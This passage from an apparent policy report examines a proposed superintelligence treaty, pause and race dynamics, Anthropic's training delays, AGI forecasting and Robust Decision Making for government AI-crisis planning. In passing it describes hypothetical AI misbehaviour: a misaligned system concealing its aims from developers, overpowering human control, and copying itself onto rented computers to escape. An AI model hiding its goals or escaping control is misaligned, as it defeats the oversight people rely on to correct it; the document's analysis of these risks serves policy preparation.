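Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone within their borders do so. They must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-signatories from doing the same. Article II defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is treated as trying to build it, so inspectors need not prove intent.

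Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency to administer the treaty and verify compliance. Article VIII also restricts research, including work on better training methods, training on consumer hardware, alternatives to machine learning and more efficient chips.

MIRI has also published a fuller agreement with numerical limits on computing power. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training runs above 10^22 arithmetic operations would need monitoring, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. The limit for post-training, which refines an existing model, would be 10^23. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the ban would cover much smaller models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the postponement as lasting until adequate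 safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

*Article I* says the parties must avoid anything that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. A run of harmless steps is no reason to think the next one is safer. For example, if superintelligence is at most ten steps of progress away, and each step is equally likely to be the one that reaches it, the first step has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If it doesn't, the second has a one in nine chance, and if the first five don't, the sixth has a one in five chance.

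But uncertainty alone does not favour stopping. Superintelligence might be equally likely to arrive at any of the next hundred steps, in which case the next step has a 1 percent chance of producing it, and a halt would give up a lot of useful AI. A developer should take the step if its benefit exceeds that chance multiplied by the loss. Uncertainty about timing affects only the chance, and the argument for halting depends mostly on the size of the loss, which Yudkowsky and Soares take to be everyone's death.

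### The cost of error on each side

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a choice well enough to make it. They tried part of the method on the decision whether to sign the treaty, which falls to the heads of government of the countries that develop frontier AI.

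If governments wrongly refuse to sign the treaty, humanity goes extinct. If they wrongly sign, their countries lose the economic, military, scientific and medical benefits of frontier AI, and may fall behind countries that stay out or cheat. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a cure for cancer arriving many years late. They note that governments could reverse either choice, by withdrawing from the treaty or by signing it later.

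Signing later is the less reliable option because it works only until someone builds a system that nobody can stop, and a government may not know when that is about to happen.

Barrett and colleagues break the book's argument into four claims, all of which must hold:

- current techniques can reach superintelligence
- the resulting system would not share human goals
- it could overpower human control
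- the first fatal failure would be final, with no usable warning

Someone who gives the first of the four claims a 60 percent chance of being true, and each later one the same chance if those before it are true, should put the probability of all four at about 13 percent. That is far below the certainty expressed in the book's title, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses how governments should respond to even a 10 percent chance of extinction.

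The case for signing also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must act now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these claims far less fully. They add that the book's framing leaves out safer training techniques, steps a country could take alone, and disasters that less capable AI could cause, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

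They also place superintelligence in the hardest of four categories of evidence, which covers systems with no predecessors and no mature theory. For these systems, experts can judge only the quality of the reasoning. The paper recommends decisions that increase understanding of poorly understood systems, by developing them iteratively or deploying them gradually. The treaty would ban much of this. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, like Häggström, that a misaligned system would hide its aims, so the early versions would mislead developers. Much of the disagreement about halting is over whether weaker systems give useful warning of what stronger ones will do.

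### When maximin is reasonable

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Few people object to its weak form. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A much stronger form requires maximin, the rule of judging options only by their worst outcomes.

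In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version of the strong form of the precautionary principle. He restricted it to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, since otherwise people could use any imagined threat to veto any action.

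Superintelligence seems to meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on who is deciding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone in that position today, the minimum that a halt secures is an early death, and a cure is worth far more. Someone with an impersonal view could accept the condition more easily, because a few decades of lost benefits are small compared with the loss of all later generations.

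The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more sceptical in a 2020 article on maximin. He thinks it is usually a terrible rule for regulators, because it makes people worse off overall. It becomes attractive when nobody can assign probabilities, or when extreme disasters are unusually likely compared with moderate ones. Even then, he sees a problem with the rule if removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. He calls unlikely but enormous benefits "miracles", the mirror image of worst cases, and AI may bring both.

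Another objection is that halting could also end in catastrophe. Humanity might die in an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented, or enforcing the treaty might start a nuclear war. In the invented table in the first section, the halt was the best option under maximin because its payoff was 10 in every scenario. If we add a scenario in which all three options end in a catastrophe worth −100, their worst outcomes are the same, so maximin ranks them equally.

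Supporters of a halt can reply that these disasters are less likely than one caused by superintelligence. If other threats have a 0.1 percent chance per year of wiping out humanity, the total risk is about 3 percent over a 30-year halt and takes about a century to reach 10 percent. Even that overstates the risk added by halting, unless superintelligence would have removed these threats. The reply holds only if the 0.1 percent is roughly correct. Anyone who compares probabilities this way is also no longer using maximin, so the case for a halt then needs at least rough probability estimates.

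### How a pause can misfire

Bostrom favours a short pause once developers have a system they could deploy, but he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, for example, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Amodei similarly thinks the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones.

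Those who want to act early reply that a pause takes a long time to prepare. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. They said society may need "the option to buy time" but currently lacks the means to do so.

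A pause can also stop only the careful developers. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader imagines that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60 percent if a competitor does. These numbers favor staying in the race over stopping alone, but by less than 20 points, because Anthropic might lose. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, its presence raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 percent. Stopping would be better if Anthropic's presence made everyone hurry enough to lower each developer's chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 points. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

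The usual answer to this problem is an agreement that covers everyone. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. The group thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, the group thinks American developers should resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead.

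A pause may also create an overhang, in which chips and ideas pile up and progress jumps when the pause ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore proposes restricting the use of new models inside a company but letting training continue. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict research on algorithms and chips too. That should shrink the overhang, but it requires far more intrusive controls, which governments could abuse or keep long after the danger has passed. Supporters point out that countries already accept inspections of nuclear material. But software is easier to hide, so the proposals concentrate on large computing facilities.

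### Whether rival states would agree

Many critics think a moratorium is impossible because each country gains by racing while the other stops. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tested this claim with a game between two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Each state chooses to race or to pause. A pausing state that wins always keeps control, while a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing it. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

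Racing makes a state faster, and against a pausing rival it multiplies the state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ measures how much luck, as opposed to capability, decides the winner. If the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing raises the state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The table shows one state's expected payoffs in that case, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the winner takes everything (W = 1).

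| Cost of losing control, C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

An outcome is stable if neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the only stable outcome is the race that critics expect, even though both states would be better off if both paused. When C is 3, a state prefers to pause if it trusts its rival to pause and to race if it doesn't, so the outcome depends on diplomacy and verification. When C is 10, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

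A mutual pause is stable if, for each state,

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1,

where r is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For equal states in the table's case, the threshold is about 1.6. Pausing becomes the best choice regardless of the rival at about 8.9. Both figures fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or luck matters more.

If one state is clearly ahead, with an 88 percent chance of winning, it prefers to pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Above that level, both states pause without having to trust each other.

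The result shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, but the "pause" in the game is much more attractive than the treaty, because one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence and neither loses anything by waiting. If a mutual halt left both without superintelligence, and each valued that at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 4. Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same C, but in practice the government that worries least about losing control could prevent an agreement.

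As evidence that governments are becoming more worried, Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the creation of national safety institutes. These are real changes, but signing a declaration requires little sacrifice. Giving up a military or commercial advantage would be much stronger evidence that a government believes C is above the threshold.

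### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can make it safe. He still wants developers to slow down, because AI now helps build its successors.

Anthropic postponed the first main stage of its next model's training, called pretraining, from November to January. Amodei said the extra time was mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

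Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives two estimates of how much such measures would delay later milestones. The second is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
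|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The waiting period has a modest effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but neither independently confirms the other because both use the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

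Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to about 85 even though the driver needs to stop. Lifland is more positive about the waiting period, partly because it lets a company practise the technique, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

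The six-week delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, and it did almost nothing to postpone dangerous capabilities. Better security could stop a thief from taking the model and ending any later pause, and this benefit does not depend on how long those capabilities are postponed. Outsiders can't easily tell how much security and alignment improved, and one reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

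### When waiting is worth its cost

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It is greatest when one option is irreversible and better information may arrive before the decision. Waiting has no option value if the information could not change the decision.

Suppose that a superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Launching a safe one is worth 100, launching a dangerous one is worth −100, and not launching is worth 0. Launching now has an expected value of 80 − 20 = 60. Waiting a year for tests lowers the expected value by 5. If the tests never reject a safe system, waiting is better as long as they catch more than a quarter of dangerous ones. If they also reject a tenth of safe systems, they must catch more than 65 percent of dangerous ones.

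In general, for someone who would otherwise launch, waiting pays if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G,

where p is the chance that the system is dangerous, d the share of dangerous systems the tests catch, and L the loss from launching one. On the other side, c is the cost of waiting, f the share of safe systems the tests wrongly reject, and G the gain from launching a safe one.

If the possible loss is larger, with a dangerous system worth −1,000, launching now has an expected value of −120, so the default is not to build. Even with no false alarms, waiting for tests is then better than never building only if the tests catch at least 62.5 percent of dangerous systems.

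The formula helps explain why people who agree that the risk is high disagree about the length of a delay. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, d is rising quickly and a moderate delay is worth a lot. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a misaligned system would conceal its aims, d may stay near zero for years. A short delay would then achieve little, and the case for a long one would depend on progress in theory or on new methods for looking inside models.

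A halt now might not stop the learning Amodei hopes for if researchers could keep studying existing models, but they could not check whether their findings apply to more capable ones. In Häggström's comparison, stopping the car makes sense because the driver can wait for the fog to lift or get out and look for the edge. A halt needs a similar way to learn about the danger, and its supporters should be able to say what that would be.

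Fourteen days is probably too short to learn much about the most worrying failures. annawang suggests an initial wait of about 10 days, possibly rising to 90, because problems that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of AI agents take longer to appear. As in Bostrom's testing model, it is also better to end a delay based on results than on a date fixed in advance. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants such a pause, lasting until alignment and security are in a much better state. Anthropic's promise to extend its own delay if necessary is weaker, because the company itself decides whether it is satisfied.

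Governments can create the option to pause AI development before they agree on how likely its possible outcomes are. This would require ways to monitor large computing facilities, inspectors whom rival countries trust, and a prior agreement on what evidence would trigger a halt. A government that thinks halting today would be a mistake still has reason to make these preparations if it can imagine a test result that would change its mind.

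## How a government can plan without a reliable forecast

Inspectors and monitoring systems take years to set up, so a government that wants the option of pausing AI development has to start before it knows when it will need to pause. The same is true of most other preparations for advanced AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Gopal Sarma and three colleagues at RAND reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is how they define AGI. They advise governments to prepare for scenarios drawn from these forecasts rather than plan around any one date.

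### Why forecasts of AGI are weak

Nobody can build a track record of predicting when AGI will first arrive, as weather forecasters do with daily forecasts, because it will happen at most once. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Some forecasters have excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but those records may be a poor guide to their accuracy on an unprecedented event.

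The tests that forecasters use to track AI progress quickly become less useful. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, and so many models have since scored in the high 80s that the exam is barely useful for telling them apart. Some models may also score well because they have already seen the questions. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time.

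Only a few people have built detailed models of when AGI will arrive. The most influential, by Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computing power would match the human brain and projects when developers will be able to use that much. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and how much this matters depends on how fast the computing power used for training grows. For leading models, it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a thousandfold error in the estimate would move the projected date by only four or five years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would move the date by 20 years. Cotra's model has had thoughtful critics, but no independent group has systematically tried to reproduce its results.

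Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was growing at a steady rate, and chipmakers came to use that rate as a timetable because they expected to fall behind if they missed it. A forecast that AGI is near may similarly attract money and talent that speed up its development, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

Sarma and colleagues still think forecasts contain useful information. They rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates, as robust signals. They give their lowest rating to predictions of a specific year.

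### What the surveys found, and when

In the expert survey they rely on most, from 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. For the full automation of labor, the median was 2116, down from 2164. The two 2023 answers are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Part of the gap may reflect the time it takes to put a technology to use, but the wording clearly affects the answers.

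The summary of the RAND report calls the survey behind the 2047 figure the most recent large survey as of early 2026, probably because the journal article about it came out in 2025. A later chapter mentions a newer one. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a continuing panel of experts in November 2025, and the median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast concerns AI's impact, so it can't replace the 2047 figure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but Metaculus uses a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than the one many experts use.

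Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text. Sarma and colleagues say that the drafts contained invented citations, wrong dates and misattributed quotations, and that every coauthor then checked every reference. Some errors remain. The summary correctly defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform humans at every task, but a later chapter defines it as doing most jobs as well as a typical human, a definition taken from an older survey. Anyone who applied the 2047 date to this easier milestone would expect it too late. One table places leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, but an earlier chapter reports a score of about 85 percent.

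A more important slip is that the report calls a European policy assessment "independent" when citing it to support the claim that different methods agree. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele et al., 2025) found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but RAND published it jointly with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It also reviewed much of the same evidence, so its agreement adds little. The case against relying on a single date does not depend on this study.

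### Whether P(doom) should inform policy

If experts can't reliably predict when AGI will arrive, their estimates of whether it will kill everyone may be even less reliable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters have no past cases to draw on and no well-tested theory like the one used to forecast asteroid impacts, so they have only personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should base burdensome restrictions on that judgment.

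In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions, debated the risks of AI. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion.

The gap is large enough to change policy. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the experts' figure is about 0.4 percent per decade and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 percent. In Jones's baseline model of safety spending, where the danger falls within ten years, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 0.26 percent. A government using this model would spend at least that much if it believed the experts and nothing if it believed the superforecasters.

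People who defend such estimates reply that a government still has to judge the risk even if it rejects the numbers. If it refuses to restrict AI because the risk is unknown, it acts as if the risk were too small to justify restrictions. The blogger Scott Alexander adds, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), that some forecasters are well calibrated on one-off events, so a probability can be informative without a long series of similar cases. This is true of elections and wars, where forecasters can check how well they did, but it is harder to apply to extinction.

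Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and want governments to respond faster to new evidence. When such policies are enough, governments don't need to estimate the risk. But this approach rules out in advance any policy that is justified only if the danger is real, which includes most proposals for a halt.

Military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Governments could plan for AI the same way. They would still need a probability to decide what is plausible, but a rough one would do. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or that have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a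 year. Despite their disagreement, the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament would both put extinction from AI above that likelihood threshold.

P(doom) therefore seems good enough for deciding whether a danger deserves a plan, but not for deciding how much a country should give up to avoid it. It also can't help anyone choose between plans unless it is estimated for a specific policy, so Sarma and colleagues ask forecasters for conditional estimates, such as how the forecast would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

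### Which policies depend on the date

The usual argument for planning for an early arrival is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and a government is unprepared, dangerous systems may spread without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, a government that prepared for the early 2030s will have paid too early for inspectors, technical staff and monitoring that would have been useful anyway.

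Sarma and colleagues also set out the opposing case. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Early rules can favor large companies that can afford lawyers, hold back open-source developers and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The argument from unequal losses can also justify almost any amount of spending, since someone can defend each further measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

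One approach is to look first for investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. For example, strict safety rules for the near future depend on AGI being close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it being further away. For these policies, a government should state its assumptions about timing openly and decide in advance when to review them.

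The table summarizes their advice on when to act in three areas.

| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system shows a dangerous capability, even before release | The system can do harm as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing and skills | Continuously | These take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Jobs and retraining | When employment, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these effects, but need the programs in place beforehand |

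This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest choices. For example, whether a government should license AI developers depends on when transformative AI arrives, and a wrong decision would do serious harm. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of the preparations would come too late on the shortest timelines.

A good trigger has to leave enough time to respond. One proposed trigger is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. The research group METR estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. The length of tasks that AI could complete at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

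Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for AI that can do a three-week project, or 120 hours of work. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months, the government should start preparing when AI can do tasks of about 11 hours. If the length doubles every four months, it should start at about two hours, a level that AI had passed before METR's estimate. In both cases, a government that waited until AI could do the three-week project would start two years late.

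Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers but warn against tying an automatic response to them. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. A trigger that only starts a review is easier to agree on, but the review may end with a decision to do nothing.

AI companies have gone further in their written policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the levels of dangerous capability that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have defined, each of which requires stronger safeguards. However, these policies apply within one company and treat each hazard separately. They don't specify a response to combined hazards, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. The paper adds that the published thresholds differ between companies, that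 outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a system has crossed one, and that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for a shared set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action and what they would do. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could reveal that two organizations each expect the other to shut a system down. But a badly chosen trigger can cause false alarms, which make people ignore it, or fail to go off when it should, which lets harm build up.

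### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans made for it did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. The weakness of the predict-then-act approach is that a plan made for the predicted event may not suit the one that happens. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can also undermine public trust.

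Robust Decision Making, which Lempert helped develop at RAND, starts with proposed plans rather than a forecast. Analysts test each plan against a very large number of possible futures, find out when it fails, and use those failures to design a better one.

The people involved agree on the parts of the problem: the actions they could take, the uncertain facts they can't control, a model that connects those actions and facts to results, and the measures of success. For a flood wall, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* suggests that the actions could be different wall heights and the model could include water levels.

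Suppose a government wants a team with the skills and legal powers to shut down an AI system that has copied itself onto rented computers. It must decide when to build the team without knowing whether the first such escape is 1 or 20 years away. Building the team could take 1 to 6 years. A clear warning sign could appear 1 to 6 years before the escape, so it may already be visible if the escape is near. A plan succeeds if the team is working no later than one year after the escape and the government wastes no more than the cost of a full team for eight years before it.

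**The government tests each plan in every future.** With time counted in whole years, the example has 20 × 6 × 6 = 720 futures. Building the full team now succeeds in 354 of them, and waiting for the warning sign succeeds in 490. Real studies apply the same principle, but they often use thousands of futures and need a computer simulation.

**The next step is to find the conditions under which each plan fails.** Software searches the results for a short description that covers most of a plan's failures. When building now fails, it is usually because the escape comes late and the team has nothing to do for too long. Waiting fails in 162 of the 180 futures in which the team takes at least four years to build and the warning comes at most three years ahead, and those 162 are 70 percent of its failures. The government now knows to worry about the gap between how much warning it gets and how long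 the team needs to build.

The government can then revise the plan and test it again. It could hire a small core team now, at a tenth of the full cost, to draft the laws and train staff. If this halves the time needed to build the full team after the warning, the revised plan succeeds in 670 futures. It fails only if building the team would otherwise take at least five years and either the warning or the escape is just one year away. If the core team saves only a quarter of the time, the plan succeeds in 553 futures, still more than either original plan.

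| Plan | All 720 futures | Escape within 10 years | Escape in 11 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full team now | 49% | 82% | 17% |
| Wait for the warning sign | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Core team now, expand at the warning | 93% | 92% | 94% |

The revised plan is adaptive, meaning that it combines a step to take now, a sign to watch for and a further step to take when the sign appears. Adaptive plans often do well in this kind of analysis because they postpone the expensive part until there is more information. But they work only if people can see the sign and will act on it, so they depend on the triggers discussed above.

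An analysis can identify the conditions that favor each policy instead of picking a single winner. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 sets of assumptions to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. The combination could do better than taxes alone if buyers had different preferences and if wider use made the technology much cheaper or taught people more about it. Robalino and Lempert also worked out how probable high climate damage and these economic conditions would have to be for each policy to perform best. Politicians could then debate those probabilities directly, knowing which ones mattered.

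### Hidden probabilities and good-enough plans

The table also shows the main theoretical problem with the method. The analysts never wrote down a probability, but their choice of escape dates had the same effect as one. Building now looks worse than waiting over all 720 futures, but it would have looked better if they had considered only escapes within ten years. If every future within each half of the period is equally likely, building now beats waiting when the chance of an escape in the first ten years is above about 76 percent.

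Some analysts count probability estimates instead of futures, and prefer the plan that does well enough under the largest share of those estimates. Suppose three estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, 2, 10 and 30 percent, all fit the evidence. An analyst who gives each estimate an equal chance of being correct has in effect assigned the catastrophe a probability of 14 percent. She could then use ordinary expected utility, and the uncertainty would no longer be deep. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this problem in detail.

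Mogensen and Thorstad defend the method by arguing that none of the three estimates has to be correct. The evidence may be too poor to support any exact figure, in which case it is reasonable to keep the whole range. The number of estimates that favor a plan then measures how widely the plan is supported, not how likely each estimate is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, because practitioners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct figure to find.

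The reply doesn't work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find this version of the objection harder to answer. The objection matters most when the ranking of plans changes with the mix of futures. In the example, the core-team plan ranks first in both halves of the period, so people who disagree about the date can still choose it. When no plan ranks first throughout, the analysts should report the probability at which the ranking changes, as Robalino and Lempert did.

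Mogensen and Thorstad defend settling for a good-enough plan by comparing it with the domain criterion, a rule that picks the plan that is best under the largest share of probability estimates. This rule works like an election in which each voter names one candidate. If 60 percent of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot offers two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 percent for each version, even though nobody has changed their mind about the tax.

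Government plans are easy to divide in this way because any plan has many possible versions. Approval voting avoids the problem because people who like the combination can support both versions. A rule that counts how often a plan is good enough avoids it in the same way, but only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. Robust Decision Making usually defines "good enough" as a small regret compared with the best available plan, so adding a new plan can make an old one fail. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for catastrophes, because the end of life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if no available plan could have prevented it.

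They regard this as only a partial defense, because other voting systems avoid a cutoff and may be better. They also note that nobody can yet show from experience that the method leads to better long-term decisions. Its supporters, like AGI forecasters, would need to check results that lie decades ahead.

### What has been tried for AI

No one appears to have published a full application of Robust Decision Making to transformative AI, with a simulation model, thousands of futures and repeated revision of the plans. The closest attempt, a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, uses the method's principles without a simulation. They collected scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. They then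 rated how useful various government capabilities would be in each scenario, and whether a competent government could improvise them in time.

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it listed, and each judgment rests on at most two ratings. Government agencies' ability to mobilize and joint action with other countries both ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried, but not under one that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilization passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while the power to contain AI systems already in use passed in 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

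Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of scenarios implicitly gives some possibilities more weight than others. In an older American exercise, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. The new set is also skewed, because most of its scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. Choosing the features in advance lets critics see such choices, but it does not make them neutral.

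In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, officials, researchers and people from industry spend two hours responding to an imaginary crisis. Girven, who works on the project, reports that RAND has run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks the government for help. Across six runs, players needed a credible way to check the company's claim, an established way to work with AI laboratories, and the ability to analyze threats and act quickly.

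Sarma and colleagues report that players in RAND's 2024 exercises recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The exercises are useful for exposing such disagreements and missing arrangements. They can't show which policy would work, because the organizers and players decide what happens next, and 52 runs cover few of the possible combinations of events.

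RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy does not aim to win the AGI race or to slow it. A government could compare it with racing and with a treaty by testing all three against the same possible futures, though it would need a model of how rival states respond.

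A government can make some inexpensive improvements without waiting for that model. Mengesha and colleagues suggest deciding now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and checking whether it already has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 as cases in which people had to build such networks during the emergency.

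## What a donor should fund when long-run effects are unknown

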